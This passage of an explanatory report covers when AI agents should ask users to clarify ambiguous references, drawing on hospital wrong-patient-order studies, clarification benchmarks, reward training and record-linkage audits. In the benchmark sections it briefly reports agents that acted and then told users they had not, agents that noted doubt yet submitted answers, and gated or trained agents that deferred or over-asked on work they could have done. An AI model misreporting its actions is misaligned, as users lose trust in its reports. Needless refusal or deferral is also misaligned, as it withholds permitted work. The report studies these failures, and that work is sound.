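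Using this measure, Adelman and colleagues estimated that clinicians at four hospitals had placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. That is about 58 in every 100,000 orders, according to Columbia University. Voluntary reports had suggested only nine wrong-patient orders a year at an average hospital.

The researchers then assigned 4,028 clinicians at random to three groups and followed about 900,000 ordering sessions from December 2010 to June 2011.

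| Group | Before placing an order | Odds of a retract-and-reorder event |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing extra | – |
| Confirm | See the patient's name, gender and age, and click once | 16% lower (2 to 28%) |
| Re-enter | Type the patient's initials, gender and age | 40% lower (29 to 50%) |

The figures in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals. Both checks helped, but typing in the patient's details prevented more than twice as many mistakes as clicking to confirm them. This is probably because clinicians can click without reading, whereas typing makes them think about which patient they mean. Typing also took longer, so part of the benefit may come from slowing clinicians down.

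*Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System* (2015) also supports the idea that a pause helps. It examined a confirmation box that clinicians in five emergency departments could not close for 2.5 seconds. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30 percent, nearly twice the reduction from the single click in the randomized trial. The two results aren't directly comparable, because this study took place in different hospitals and mainly compared periods before and after the change.

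Retract-and-reorder also misses the most serious mistakes. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes the events it captures as near misses, which the clinician corrected before they reached the patient. If typing in the details mostly prevents slips that clinicians would have noticed within minutes, patients benefit less than the 40 percent suggests. Researchers usually assume that near misses and harmful mistakes have the same causes, which is plausible but hard to check.

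### Re-entry from memory

A hospital in the Bronx tried a similar check in its emergency department. Clinicians had to type the patient's initials and year of birth, and the system blocked the order if they got these wrong repeatedly. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports that near misses fell 35 percent, from about 6 a week to 4. The study was small, with only eight weeks of data after the change and no control group, but the reduction is close to the one in the randomized trial.

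Its more useful finding is that a clinician in the wrong record could still pass the check. The box covered about three quarters of the screen, but the patient's name and year of birth remained visible at the top of the record behind it, so the clinician could copy them into the box. An agent's question has the same weakness if the answer is visible when the agent asks. If the agent has a draft email to Alex Chen open and asks for the recipient's surname, the user may copy it from the draft.

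Typing in the details took little time. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* reports that it added 6.2 seconds per session at first, and 4.0 seconds for clinicians who were more familiar with the system. It cites 6.6 seconds for the randomized trial.

Checks take much more time in total when they appear every time. In the study of delayed confirmation, clinicians looked at the box for an average of 4.2 seconds, and preventing one near miss took 1.5 hours of their time, or roughly 1,300 confirmations. This is mainly because mistakes were already rare. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the rate fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders, so nearly all the confirmations concerned the right patient.

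An agent can do much better if it asks only when it has a reason to doubt. When the agent's confidence is 0.65, about three questions prevent one mistake, provided that users answer correctly. An agent that asked for confirmation before every email would be in the same position as the hospitals, and asking every time would be justified only if a mistake were more than 1,000 times as bad as a question.

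### Saying yes out of habit

People who see the same prompt many times may approve it without reading it. This is rational up to a point. If the agent has the right recipient 99 times out of 100, a user who always approves will be right just as often and will save the time spent checking.

The hospital evidence suggests that a check becomes less effective as people get used to it, but still helps. Wrong-patient orders in the five emergency departments fell by 30 percent immediately after the change. Two years later, when clinicians had seen the box many times, these orders were still 24.8 percent below their original level. This is only indirect evidence about AI agents, because a hospital order can injure someone and clinicians may take more care over it than most users would over an email.

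A yes can be weak evidence if users often confirm without reading the question. Suppose a user asked "Did you mean Alex Chen?" reads the question properly 60 percent of the time and otherwise just says yes. The user will always say yes if they meant Chen, but will also say yes 40 percent of the time if they meant someone else. A yes is then 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as likely when the user meant Chen as when they didn't. It raises Chen's probability from 0.65 to 0.82, still far below the 0.99 that the agent needs before it sends the contract.

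Suppose the agent asks for the surname instead, without displaying any names, and users type the wrong one 1 percent of the time. The reply "Chen" is at least 99 times as likely if the user meant Chen as if they meant someone else, which raises the probability that they meant Chen above 0.99. Even a user who would say yes to anything without paying attention has to think of a particular person to give a surname.

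These percentages are invented. An operator can estimate the real ones from how users respond when the agent proposes the wrong record. If users accept 40 percent of wrong proposals, the agent should give their approval little weight.

Sometimes a reminder that needs no reply works as well as a question. Adelman later led a study that displayed patients' photographs in the medical record, either in an always-visible banner, a box that the clinician had to click, or both. Every version reduced wrong-patient orders compared with no photograph, according to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Displaying Patient Photos in Medical Records Reduces Errors, Improves Patient Safety*. The banner did about as well as the box. Adelman concluded that the box was probably not worth the added *alert fatigue*, the tendency to ignore warnings after seeing too many.

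*Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* also links photographs in the banner to fewer wrong-patient orders, based on about 2.6 million orders. The photographs were not assigned at random, so other differences between the patients could explain part of the result.

An agent could use the same approach for actions that are easy to undo. If it shows Chen's photograph, job title and company next to a draft invitation, a user who meant Kumar has a good chance of noticing the mistake without having to answer a question.

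### Options, an identifying detail, or yes and no

A list of options suits a user who knows the candidates and is allowed to see them. The list should be short and always include "someone else". The order matters less if the options look clearly different.

When an agent asks which person a user meant, it should show the details that best distinguish the candidates, such as their full names and jobs. Options like "Alex C., Alex K. or Alex O." are easy to mix up. Hospitals have had the same problem with newborns, who often have no first name yet, so a ward could have a Babygirl Jackson, a Babygirl Johnson and a Babygirl Jones at the same time. One intensive care unit began to include the mother's first name, as in "Wendysgirl Jackson". Columbia University reports that the odds of a near-miss wrong-patient order fell by 36 percent, though this was a comparison of one unit before and after the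 change.

The agent should ask for an identifying detail, without suggesting possible answers, when the candidates are strangers to the user or when the user might pick an option without thinking. This is normal in customer service. The detail must be something that the user probably knows and that differs between the records. If possible, the lookup should compare the user's answer with the records, so that the agent never sees the accounts that don't match. For an action that can't be undone, asking the user to type the detail is worth the few extra seconds.

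A yes-or-no question is enough when the agent already has strong evidence and a mistake would do little harm. For the lunch invitation, "Shall I invite Alex Chen from marketing?" gives the user a chance to object and takes a second to answer. The question should name the person and include a detail that the other candidates don't share. A yes is not enough when the agent is choosing between close candidates for an irreversible action, when the same user has approved a long run of similar prompts, or when the user may not know which record is right, as with the customers who confirmed whichever account the agent had chosen.

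For the contract, the agent can offer a list, because all three people are in the user's address book. It could ask whether the contract should go to Alex Chen in marketing, Alex Kumar in engineering, Alex Ortiz at the supplier, or someone else. If the user replies "the one who worked on the launch", the agent should explain that both Chen and Kumar did and ask for the surname or the job. If the user replies "Alex Volkov", the agent should search again under that name instead of choosing the closest of the three.

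## Testing and training agents to ask

After choosing a threshold and a way of asking, a developer still has to check that the agent asks at the right times. The test needs both ambiguous and clear requests, because using only ambiguous ones favors an agent that always asks, and using only clear ones favors an agent that never does.

### The gate in the entity-binding test

Babu and Indukuri tested six methods of using tools, with 300 runs each and 1,800 in total. Four methods required the agent to act. The other two added a check before the action and let the agent defer, either by asking the user or by not acting.

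The gate gives every candidate a score between 0 and 1 and allows the action only if the best candidate meets two conditions:

- *Minimum confidence*: best score > τ
- *Minimum lead*: best score − runner-up's score > δ

Suppose τ is 0.8 and δ is 0.2. Two reservations for Sophia Silva might each score 0.95 because both match the name perfectly. They pass the first condition, but their scores are tied, so the gate blocks the cancellation. A single candidate with a score of 0.5 fails the first condition.

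If the scores are probabilities that add up to 1, as in the Alex example, the minimum lead makes no difference at these values. A candidate above 0.8 leaves less than 0.2 for the others combined, so it always leads by more than 0.6. The minimum lead matters mainly when the agent scores each candidate separately.

In the experiment, the gate consisted of prompts instructing the model to compare the candidates and defer if it was unsure. Developers therefore can't use the results to choose values for τ and δ.

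| Method | Completed correctly | Safe success | Wrong record | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act directly | 74.0% | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Gate | 31.7% | 40.0% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Stricter gate that also records evidence | 26.0% | 34.3% | 0% | 74.0% |

*Safe success* is the share of tasks that an agent either completed correctly or rightly deferred because only the user could settle the request. The gate eliminated wrong-entity actions, but safe success fell from 74 to 40 percent. An agent that always deferred would also have taken no wrong-entity actions, but its safe success would have been 8.3 percent.

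The comparison is unfair to the agents that acted directly, because Babu and Indukuri did not let them ask. Five of the 60 tasks could not be done correctly without asking, and any action on them counted as a mistake. These tasks account for 25 of the 78 mistakes those agents made. Babu and Indukuri acknowledge that a different prompt might have made the agents safer.

Another 40 of the 78 mistakes came from eight calendar tasks that depended on timing, such as rescheduling a launch event. All five models chose the wrong event every time. They may share a weakness, or the request may have fitted the event they chose about as well as the one Babu and Indukuri intended. When several people or things shared a name, agents acting directly chose the wrong one in 20 percent of runs. They made no mistakes with document versions, similar customer accounts or near-duplicate records.

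The gate also held back many actions that would have been right. It deferred in 205 of 300 runs, while agents acting directly made only 78 mistakes. So in at least 127 of the deferred runs, the same model had chosen the right record for the same task without the gate. The reported over-asking rate of 0 percent doesn't include these cases.

### Unclear names and missing instructions

An agent can tell that "send the contract" lacks a recipient just by reading the request. If the request is "send the contract to Alex", though, the agent has to search the address book to learn that there are two people called Alex. Most tests of whether agents ask for clarification combine these two problems with several others, so an agent with a good overall score may still do badly when a name has more than one match.

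Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, used an automated process to create 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is clear, and the other differs in one detail, which gives the agent a reason not to act. To get a pair right, the agent must complete the first task and either ask or refuse on the second. An agent that ignores the difference and acts with probability *p* gets both right with probability *p* × (1 − *p*), which is at most 25 percent.

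The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 percent of pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4 percent. Gemini passed more of the clear tasks than Claude (90.5 percent against 76.5 percent) but fewer of the others (65.4 percent against 79.0 percent).

Only two of the test's eight categories are mainly about unclear requests. The rest cover problems such as broken tools and conflicting evidence. Across the 17 models, agents got an average of 51 percent of pairs right when the unclear request lacked a detail, but 39 percent when it was ambiguous. This suggests that agents find ambiguity harder to notice than a missing detail, though the tasks may differ in other ways. The scores don't measure whether an agent would have found out what the user meant, because an agent gets the same credit for refusing as for asking.

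*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests whether agents ask only when they need to. The agent is a car's voice assistant with 58 tools, and a language model plays the driver. In 50 of the tasks, the request is ambiguous, such as when the driver asks for a route to Paris and there are several. If the car's records show that this driver always wants the fastest route, the agent should look that up, and it fails if it asks. If the records don't show which route the driver would want, the agent fails if it picks one without asking.

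The researchers ran every task three times. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, passing 68 percent of the ambiguous tasks at least once and 46 percent all three times. GPT-5 also passed 68 percent at least once, but only 36 percent all three times. An operator who tried each request once could easily miss this inconsistency. In about 90 percent of the GPT-5 failures that the researchers analyzed on these tasks, the model acted or asked before gathering the available information.

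In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice gaps that only appear during the work. They took 300 programming and database tasks and removed three to five important details from each or made them unclear. Some of the gaps leave a referent ambiguous, as when a request mentions a "dominance rating" and several database columns could fit that description. Others are contradictions or missing instructions, such as a program's unspecified fallback value.

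The agent can put questions to a simulated colleague, who gives the missing detail only if the question is about one of the gaps. The score, Ask-F1, combines two measures. *Precision* is the share of the agent's questions that concern a real gap, and *recall* is the share of the gaps that the agent asks about:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to settle four of five gaps has 80 percent recall but only 8 percent precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5 percent.

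When given all the details, the four models solved 86 to 91 percent of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to ask for the details, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 38 percent. On the programming tasks, the best result fell from 88 to 12 percent. GPT-5.4 Pro asked about only 23 percent of the missing details in the database tasks, compared with 62 percent for Claude.

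The share of gaps Claude asked about fell from 63 percent to 11 percent when the researchers took away its access to the database and left it only the task description. This result, like the one from *CAR-bench*, supports searching before asking. But every task in this test had gaps, so the test doesn't measure how often an agent would interrupt a user whose request was complete.

### Noticing the doubt and not asking

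An agent can recognize that something is unclear and still carry on. Elfeki and colleagues used a language model to classify failed runs, and one type of failure was work that drifted from what the task required. In 45 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's failures of this type, the model stated in its reasoning that it was stuck but still submitted an answer. Many of the earlier agents that Zhao and colleagues tested made a similar mistake by acting on one record after correctly counting two matches.

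A test of web research agents also found that noticing ambiguity and asking about it are partly separate skills. The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching* describes the test, DiscoBench, which researchers at Tencent and Tsinghua University built from 211 mostly Chinese-language tasks with 463 ambiguous points. Some descriptions fit more than one person or thing, and others leave the period or standard of comparison unclear or contain a factual error. A simulated user supplies a clue if the agent asks a useful question.

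Adding a warning about ambiguity to the prompt raised the average score for detecting ambiguity from 45.3 to 64.9, but the share of tasks that agents completed rose only from 28.6 to 33.7 percent. Factual errors were easiest to detect because they led to contradictions during the search. Descriptions that fitted several people or things were harder to detect because each candidate could look right on its own.

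At the ambiguous points, the success rate was 93.4 percent for agents that searched and then asked, 56.5 percent for those that guessed immediately, and 51.9 percent for those that searched repeatedly and then guessed. The researchers think the repeated searches show that the agents had noticed the ambiguity. Harder questions probably also led to more searching, so the figures don't prove that searching more made the guesses worse. The success rate after asking also depends on a simulated user who always had a helpful clue.

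An agent's final message doesn't reliably show whether it acted. Liu and colleagues found that in 115 runs, or 2.6 percent of those where the agent should not have acted, it acted and then told the user it had not. In another 17.8 percent, the agent took no action but didn't explain why, so the user would not have known that it needed an answer. A test therefore has to check both the log of actions and the message.

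These tests used older models than the newest ones in the study by Zhao and colleagues. Those newest models always held back when a search counted or listed two matching records. They may well do better on the other tests too, but a model that holds back when it sees two matches may still do badly when a gap emerges halfway through a long task.

### When people ask about an unclear reference

Like agents, people don't always ask when a reference is unclear, so their behavior is an imperfect standard. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) studied 100 conversations from the building game Minecraft in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*. One player, the architect, could see a target structure and described it to another, the builder, who placed the blocks. The researchers then gave language models the same conversations up to points where something was unclear.

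There were 16 ambiguous references to things in the game world, such as "the red end" of a row with red blocks at both ends. The human builders did not ask about any of them at the time. Llama 3.3 70B asked five relevant questions, a smaller Llama 3.2 model asked two, and the older Llama 2 asked none unless the researchers prompted it to reason step by step.

People asked questions when an instruction left out a color or a direction, but when a reference was unclear, they usually placed the blocks and then asked something like "like that?" This was sensible in a game where the architect was watching and the builder could remove a block in seconds, but it sometimes caused extra work. One builder misunderstood "the previous one" and had to redo the step, whereas a model given the same instruction asked which of two places the architect meant.

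The counts are small, and one person judged which questions were relevant. The prompt also required the models to ask if an instruction might be unclear, while the human players had no such rule. The comparison therefore doesn't show that models are naturally more careful than people. It also gives an agent no reason to act first and check afterwards, as the builders did, when it is about to send a contract, because it can't take the contract back.

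### Rewarding questions that provide information

Developers can train a model to ask by rewarding useful questions, but it is hard to define "useful" in a way that a computer can score. One approach is to measure how much the user's reply helps a model predict the right answer.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, use this approach in a method called CIGAsk. During training, the model can ask a simulated user a question before it answers. A separate copy of the model, which does not change during training, then estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply:

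information gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without the reply)

If the user's reply raises the probability that they meant Alex Chen from 0.5 to 0.9, and they did mean Chen, the gain is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59 using natural logarithms. If the agent asks "Could you tell me more?" and the user replies "I want to send the contract to Alex", the probability stays at 0.5 and the gain is 0.

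This rewards a good question but doesn't penalize an agent for failing to ask one, so the researchers added a bonus that depends on whether people had labeled the request as ambiguous.

| Request | The model asks | The model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

They used reward training on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and tested it on questions about financial tables. Before that, the model had learned from about 1,300 example conversations that included clarifying questions, yet it never asked any itself. After the reward training, it asked clarifying questions for 87 percent of the ambiguous requests and 26 percent of the clear ones.

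When trained without the bonus, the model asked about only 17 percent of ambiguous requests and 4 percent of clear ones. When trained without the reward for information, it still asked often, but its answers after asking were worse, and in a 3-billion-parameter version they were almost always wrong. Rewarding a model just for asking can therefore teach it to ask questions that don't get useful information.

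The full reward also taught the model to over-ask. Only 16 percent of the requests in this collection are ambiguous. At the rates above, the model would ask about 140 ambiguous requests and 218 clear ones out of every 1,000, so 61 percent of the requests it asked about would be clear. The bonus partly explains this. If a request is ambiguous with probability *a*, asking earns 0.3*a* − 0.3(1 − *a*) on average, and not asking earns −0.3*a*. Asking is better when *a* is above one third, so the bonus alone can favor asking even when the request is probably clear.

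That might be right for sending contracts and wrong for lunch invitations. A developer should set the bonus according to how much worse a mistake is than a question.

### Training a separate model to ask

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) left the agent unchanged and trained a second, smaller model that reads the conversation and the result of each tool call, then decides whether to ask the user a question. The reward for asking is the rise in the average log-probability of the words and word fragments in a description of the user's goal, and the reward for not asking is 0.

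The reward can fail if the simulated user is too helpful. If the user reveals everything when asked "Can you give me more details?", the model learns to ask that every time. The researchers prevented this with a simulated user that gave details only in reply to specific, relevant questions.

The small model was trained on retail tasks and tested with five agents on 115 other retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agents' average success rate rose from 23.6 to 27.3 percent, with 1.2 questions per task. A larger, untrained model in the same role asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered the average success rate to 23.0 percent. The gains for individual agents could easily be due to chance, since one airline task changes the airline score by 2 percentage points.

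Rewarding questions that a language model judged to be good worked less well. With one of the agents, success rose slightly on retail tasks but fell from 14.3 to 8.0 percent on airline tasks. Allowing more questions raised success up to a moderate limit, after which it leveled off or declined, perhaps because the extra conversation distracted the agent.

The reward for information doesn't subtract anything for the user's time, so a question with a small positive gain is worth asking even if the user would find it annoying. The agent may also ask about part of the goal that it could have looked up. Subtracting a fixed amount for each question would discourage both kinds of question.

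Elfeki and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of gaps it had found. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned something general about when to ask.

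Even so, a question raises the expected reward if it has more than a 25 percent chance of finding a gap, because the expected gain and loss are equal at that point (0.3 × 0.25 = 0.1 × 0.75). The final reward lowers this threshold further. Every training task also had gaps, so the model never practiced handling a complete request without asking questions. Adding complete requests to the training set would be a simple way to reduce the risk of over-asking.

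### Learning from example conversations

*Fine-tuning* on example conversations trains a model to imitate what a good assistant would say next. *Disambiguation-Centric Finetuning Makes Enterprise Tool-Calling LLMs More Realistic and Less Risky* (Hathidara, Yu and Schreiber, 2025) introduces DiaFORGE, a system that generates such conversations. In them, the assistant has to choose between very similar business tools and obtain any details the chosen tool requires. The researchers used the conversations to train open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

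In live tests in a simulated business setting, the trained models' rate of successful tool calls was 27 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's and 49 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, though both are now old models. The result concerns choosing the right tool and filling in its details, so it doesn't show that the same training would help an agent choose between two customers with the same name.

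A model trained to imitate example conversations can copy their flaws. If the assistant asks something in every example, the model may learn to start every conversation with a question. If the examples contain vague questions that the simulated user answers helpfully anyway, the model may learn to ask those too. Imitation can also produce a model that asks too little. Li and colleagues' model never asked anything after being trained on their examples. A developer should include conversations in which the assistant rightly acts without asking, and then check how often the trained model asks.

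None of these methods penalizes more harmful mistakes more heavily, and neither does SAGE-Agent's formula for choosing questions. A developer could subtract *E* from the reward when the model acts on the wrong record and *Q* for each question it asks, with both values set for the type of action. Training would then favor the act threshold 1 − *Q*/*E* over a single level of caution for every action.

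### Designing a sound test

A test for the contract request could start with an address book that contains only one Alex, so the agent should send the contract without asking. The developer then adds a second Alex and leaves everything else unchanged. In one version, the launch records show which Alex the user meant, so the agent should check them and then send the contract. In another, both worked on the launch and only the user can say which one they meant, so the agent should ask. A last version leaves out the right Alex. Changing one thing at a time shows what the agent is responding to, as it did when Zhao and colleagues varied only what the search returned.

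The simulated user should know what a real user would know, and reveal it only when the agent asks. Some simulated users should be unable to answer, but the developer should score those cases separately, because the agent can't complete them however well it asks. Someone should also read a sample of the conversations to catch the simulated user's mistakes. Kirmayr and colleagues found mistakes by the simulated driver in only 7 of 250 ambiguous runs with GPT-5. But those mistakes were the only reason GPT-5 didn't pass four of the 50 tasks in all five runs, which lowered the share of tasks it passed every time by 8 percentage points.

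The developer then has to score wrong-entity actions, needless questions and completed tasks together. The table shows invented results for 200 requests: 100 with one matching record, and 100 with two equally likely matches that only the user can tell apart. Users always answer correctly, and the selective agent asks about 10 of the clear requests and 90 of the ambiguous ones.

| Agent | Wrong-entity actions | Needless questions | Tasks completed |
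|---|---|---|---|
| Always acts | 50 | 0 | 150 |
| Always asks | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| Always declines | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks selectively | 5 | 10 | 195 |

The selective agent isn't the best on any single measure. An agent that always declines makes no mistakes and asks no needless questions, while one that always asks makes no mistakes and completes every task.

The operator also has to adjust for how common ambiguous requests are, since they make up half of this test but may be far rarer in ordinary use. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 real requests are ambiguous. The agent that always acts would make 25 mistakes, and the one that always asks would ask 1,000 questions. The selective agent would make 2.5 mistakes on average and ask 140 questions. It is the best of the three if a mistake is between about 6 and 344 times as bad as a question. Below that range, always acting is best, and above it, always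 asking is.

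## Measuring error rates once the agent is in use

An operator has to measure how often an agent picks the wrong record during its daily work, because the operator's users, records and search tools differ from those in a benchmark. Often only the user knows which record was right.

### Four rates to track

Suppose an agent receives 10,000 requests in a month. It acts on 9,000 without asking, asks the user about 900, and reports that it found no suitable record for the other 100. The mistake counts in the last column are invented.

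| Rate | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-entity actions | Share of actions taken on the wrong record | 90 of 9,000 (1%) |
| Missed referents | Share of "nothing found" reports where the right record existed | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Needless questions | Share of questions that the request and records already answered | 540 of 900 (60%) |
| Requests sent to the user | Share of all requests that led to a question | 900 of 10,000 (9%) |

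The example leaves out actions the agent takes after a user answers its question. The operator should count those separately, because they usually go wrong for other reasons, such as the agent misreading the answer.

The first rate differs from Fellegi and Sunter's false-match rate μ, which divides the number of false matches by the number of pairs that describe different things. If each address book lists 200 people, the agent compares every request with about 199 wrong people, which makes 1.99 million non-matching pairs a month. The same 90 mistakes are 1 percent of the actions but only 0.0045 percent of those pairs. If the address books grew to 2,000 people each and the agent still made 90 mistakes, μ would fall to 0.00045 percent, although the users would be no better off. The error rates below are therefore shares of accepted matches, as is the false-match rate in Winkler's *Automatically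 Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rates*.

### Mistakes that nobody reports

An agent's log usually shows a wrong-entity action as a success, so the mistake reaches the operator's statistics only if somebody notices and complains.

Software can't find these errors just by searching the log. Doidge and colleagues point out that if anyone could check links between records with certainty, they would probably build that check into the linkage program. Similarly, if an agent could tell that an action was wrong, it would not have taken it.

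Missed referents are even harder to count. In Winkler's example, one file lists Susan K. Jones, born on January 16, 1964, and another lists Karen Smith, born on November 10, 1975. They are the same woman, who has changed her surname and uses her middle name, and the second date of birth is wrong. Nothing in the two records suggests a match, so nobody can tell how many such cases the files contain.

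Winkler concludes that estimating error rates is "likely impossible" in general without *labeled data*, cases whose right answer is known. Another difficulty is that the share of true matches among doubtful pairs of records varies unpredictably. In three sets of US census files, after Winkler set aside the pairs with very high or very low scores, 14 percent of the remaining pairs were true matches in two of the sets and 37 percent in the third. Winkler's method for estimating errors without labels worked fairly well on most of this data, but its estimate of false matches in the third set was badly off, and Winkler could not explain why.

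### Estimating the errors anyway

You can sometimes estimate how many matches are false from how often records of different people agree by chance. *Decision Rules and Error-Rate Estimation for Record Linkage Using a Probability Model* (Block, 2018) proposes this for Canada's national register of electors. Two records of the same person have the same date of birth 98.77 percent of the time, while only about 0.01 percent of other people on the register share a typical date of birth.

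Suppose that 0.1 percent of the pairs with similar names and different addresses agree on date of birth. Chance alone would make about 0.01 percent agree, so roughly a tenth of these agreements are coincidences. Each agreeing pair then has a 90 percent probability of being a true match. If Elections Canada accepted 1,000 such pairs, it could estimate the number of false matches by adding up each pair's 10 percent chance of being false, which gives about 100. Adding up the match probabilities of the rejected pairs would give the expected number of missed matches.

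An operator could estimate an agent's mistakes in the same way, by adding up the probability of error for each action. A thousand actions at a confidence of 0.99 should include about 10 mistakes if the confidence is accurate. However, the calculated error rates for the Los Angeles census were far too low, and Robach, Hof and van de Wiel (2025), in *False Discovery Estimation in Record Linkage*, found a similar problem in an Italian household survey. They linked records using only weak details, such as sex, year of birth and marital status, then checked the links against known identifiers. In northern Italy, 79 percent of one program's links were false, while its probabilities implied about 20 percent.

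A more reliable identifier can be used to check whether matches are correct. In *Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rate for the Person Identification Validation System*, the US Census Bureau removed verified Social Security numbers from records and matched the records again using names, birth dates and addresses. A match was false if it pointed to a different person than the number had identified.

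The researchers also tested Belin and Rubin's method on new data. For one search of Medicare records, the method predicted a false-match rate of 2.2 percent, but the observed rate was 0.004 percent. For a search of commercial data by date of birth, it predicted 1.7 percent, but the observed rate was 6.6 percent. The method assumes that the match weights can be made to follow bell curves, which was not possible with these weights.

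An operator can use the Census Bureau's design. Some users give a reservation number or an email address along with a name. The operator can remove that detail from a copy of the request, run the agent without letting it act, and see whether it still picks the same record. This test may underestimate the error rate, because people who supply a reservation number may also describe what they want more carefully.

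### What large linkages have found

Without a better identifier, the usual method is to have people check a sample. The UK's Office for National Statistics did this after matching the 2021 census of England and Wales to a survey that measured how many people the census had missed. Its clerks found one false match among 20,000 automatic matches and 13 among 2,000 manual matches. They also searched the census for 800 unmatched people and found 12 of them.

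The table compares this with other large linkages. ONS also linked the 2021 census to National Health Service (NHS) records and the 2011 census to benefits and National Insurance records. The New Zealand figure comes from Stats NZ's *Linking 2023 Census responses to the Integrated Data Infrastructure* (2024), and the US figures come from the Census Bureau.

| Linkage | False, as a share of accepted matches | True matches missed | Basis |
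|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 New Zealand census to government records | 0.8% | – | Stats NZ's estimate |
| 2021 census to coverage survey | 0.04% | 0.04% | Samples checked by clerks |
| 2021 census to NHS records | 0.05% | 0.01% | Samples checked by clerks |
| 2011 census to benefits and National Insurance records | 2.24% | 0.05% | ONS's estimate |
| 2011 US Medicare records, search using addresses | 0.005% | – | Verified Social Security numbers |
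| 2010 US commercial data, search using addresses | 0.185% | – | Verified Social Security numbers |
| 2010 US commercial data, search by date of birth | 6.6% | – | Verified Social Security numbers |

The best of these linkages made fewer than one false match in 1,000, but they used full names, dates of birth and addresses. A request for "Alex from the launch" offers much weaker evidence, more like the details in the Italian survey. Across that whole survey, between 23 and 70 percent of the links were false, depending on the program.

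Some of the low rates also depend on assumptions. In the linkage to NHS records, ONS assumed without checking that all matches made under its two strictest rules were true. These made up about 24 million of the 55 million matches. The highest US rate probably overstates the problem, because the Census Bureau normally uses the date-of-birth search only for records that other searches can't match, and half of the birth dates in that commercial file had missing values.

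ONS also checked its coverage-survey matches against a second method. For a small group of people, it had linked both the census and the survey to NHS numbers independently. This produced 5,528 matches, of which the original process had missed only three. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, their close agreement is stronger evidence than a larger sample checked by the same clerks.

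### Designing an audit

A simple random sample wastes most of its checks on easy cases. Shipsey and Edwards (2021), in *Quality Control and Quality Assurance Strategy for 2021 Census*, planned the ONS checks by grouping matches by score. They expected a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 among 205,000 high-scoring pairs and 1 in 1,000 among 17,000 low-scoring pairs. They planned to check about 5 percent of the first group and 54 percent of the second.

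The number to check in each group is proportional to:

*N* × √(*p* × (1 − *p*))

Here *N* is the size of the group and *p* is its expected error rate. Shipsey and Edwards took their expected rates from the previous census and roughly doubled them to be safe. An agent's operator can also multiply by the severity of a mistake, so that the audit measures harm instead of just counting errors.

Suppose the operator divides the month's 9,000 actions into four groups, by whether the user can undo the action and whether the agent's confidence was close to the act threshold. Suppose also that an irreversible mistake is 20 times as bad as a reversible one. The formula then gives roughly the split below.

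| Group | Actions | Checked | Wrong | Estimated total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, well above threshold | 7,000 | 200 | 1 | 35 |
| Reversible, near threshold | 1,000 | 100 | 4 | 40 |
| Irreversible, well above threshold | 900 | 300 | 1 | 3 |
| Irreversible, near threshold | 100 | 100 | 12 | 12 |
| **Total** | **9,000** | **700** | **18** | **90** |

To estimate the total errors in each group, the operator multiplies the errors found by the group's size and divides by the number checked. The estimated total across all groups is 90 mistakes, or 1 percent of all actions. Without this reweighting, 18 errors in 700 checks would give a rate of 2.6 percent. The difference was much larger in the NHS linkage, where 1.8 percent of the matches that clerks checked were false but the estimate for the whole linkage was 0.05 percent, because weak matches were heavily overrepresented in the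 sample.

The last group needs attention first. If the act threshold for irreversible actions is 0.99, only about one of these 100 actions should have been wrong. Twelve mistakes show that the agent is badly overconfident, and the operator should make it ask in such cases until the developer has corrected its confidence.

The estimate for the first group is much less certain. One error in 200 checks is compatible with about 1 to 190 mistakes among the 7,000 actions. An operator who mainly wants an accurate overall rate should move more checks to this group.

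Somebody also has to establish the right answer in each case. If the operator asks the user, the user should name the intended recipient without seeing the agent's choice. If staff review the records, two people can judge each case separately and a third can settle disagreements, as the Office for National Statistics did when its staff matched records by hand. Even so, about 0.65 percent of those matches were false.

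The audit should include requests on which the agent did not act. When the agent reported finding nothing, a reviewer should search the whole database, not just the agent's shortlist. When the agent asked the user a question, the reviewer should see only what the agent could have seen before it asked, and decide whether that was enough to identify which person, file or record the user meant.

An average error rate can also be low even when the rate for some people is high. Doidge and colleagues describe a study of English hospital records in which false links were related to ethnic group and premature birth. An operator should compare error rates for common and rare names, and for names that people spell in several ways.

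### When the audit finds no errors

If 300 randomly chosen actions contain no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 1 percent. An agent with that rate would get all 300 right about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In general, after *n* checks without an error, we can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

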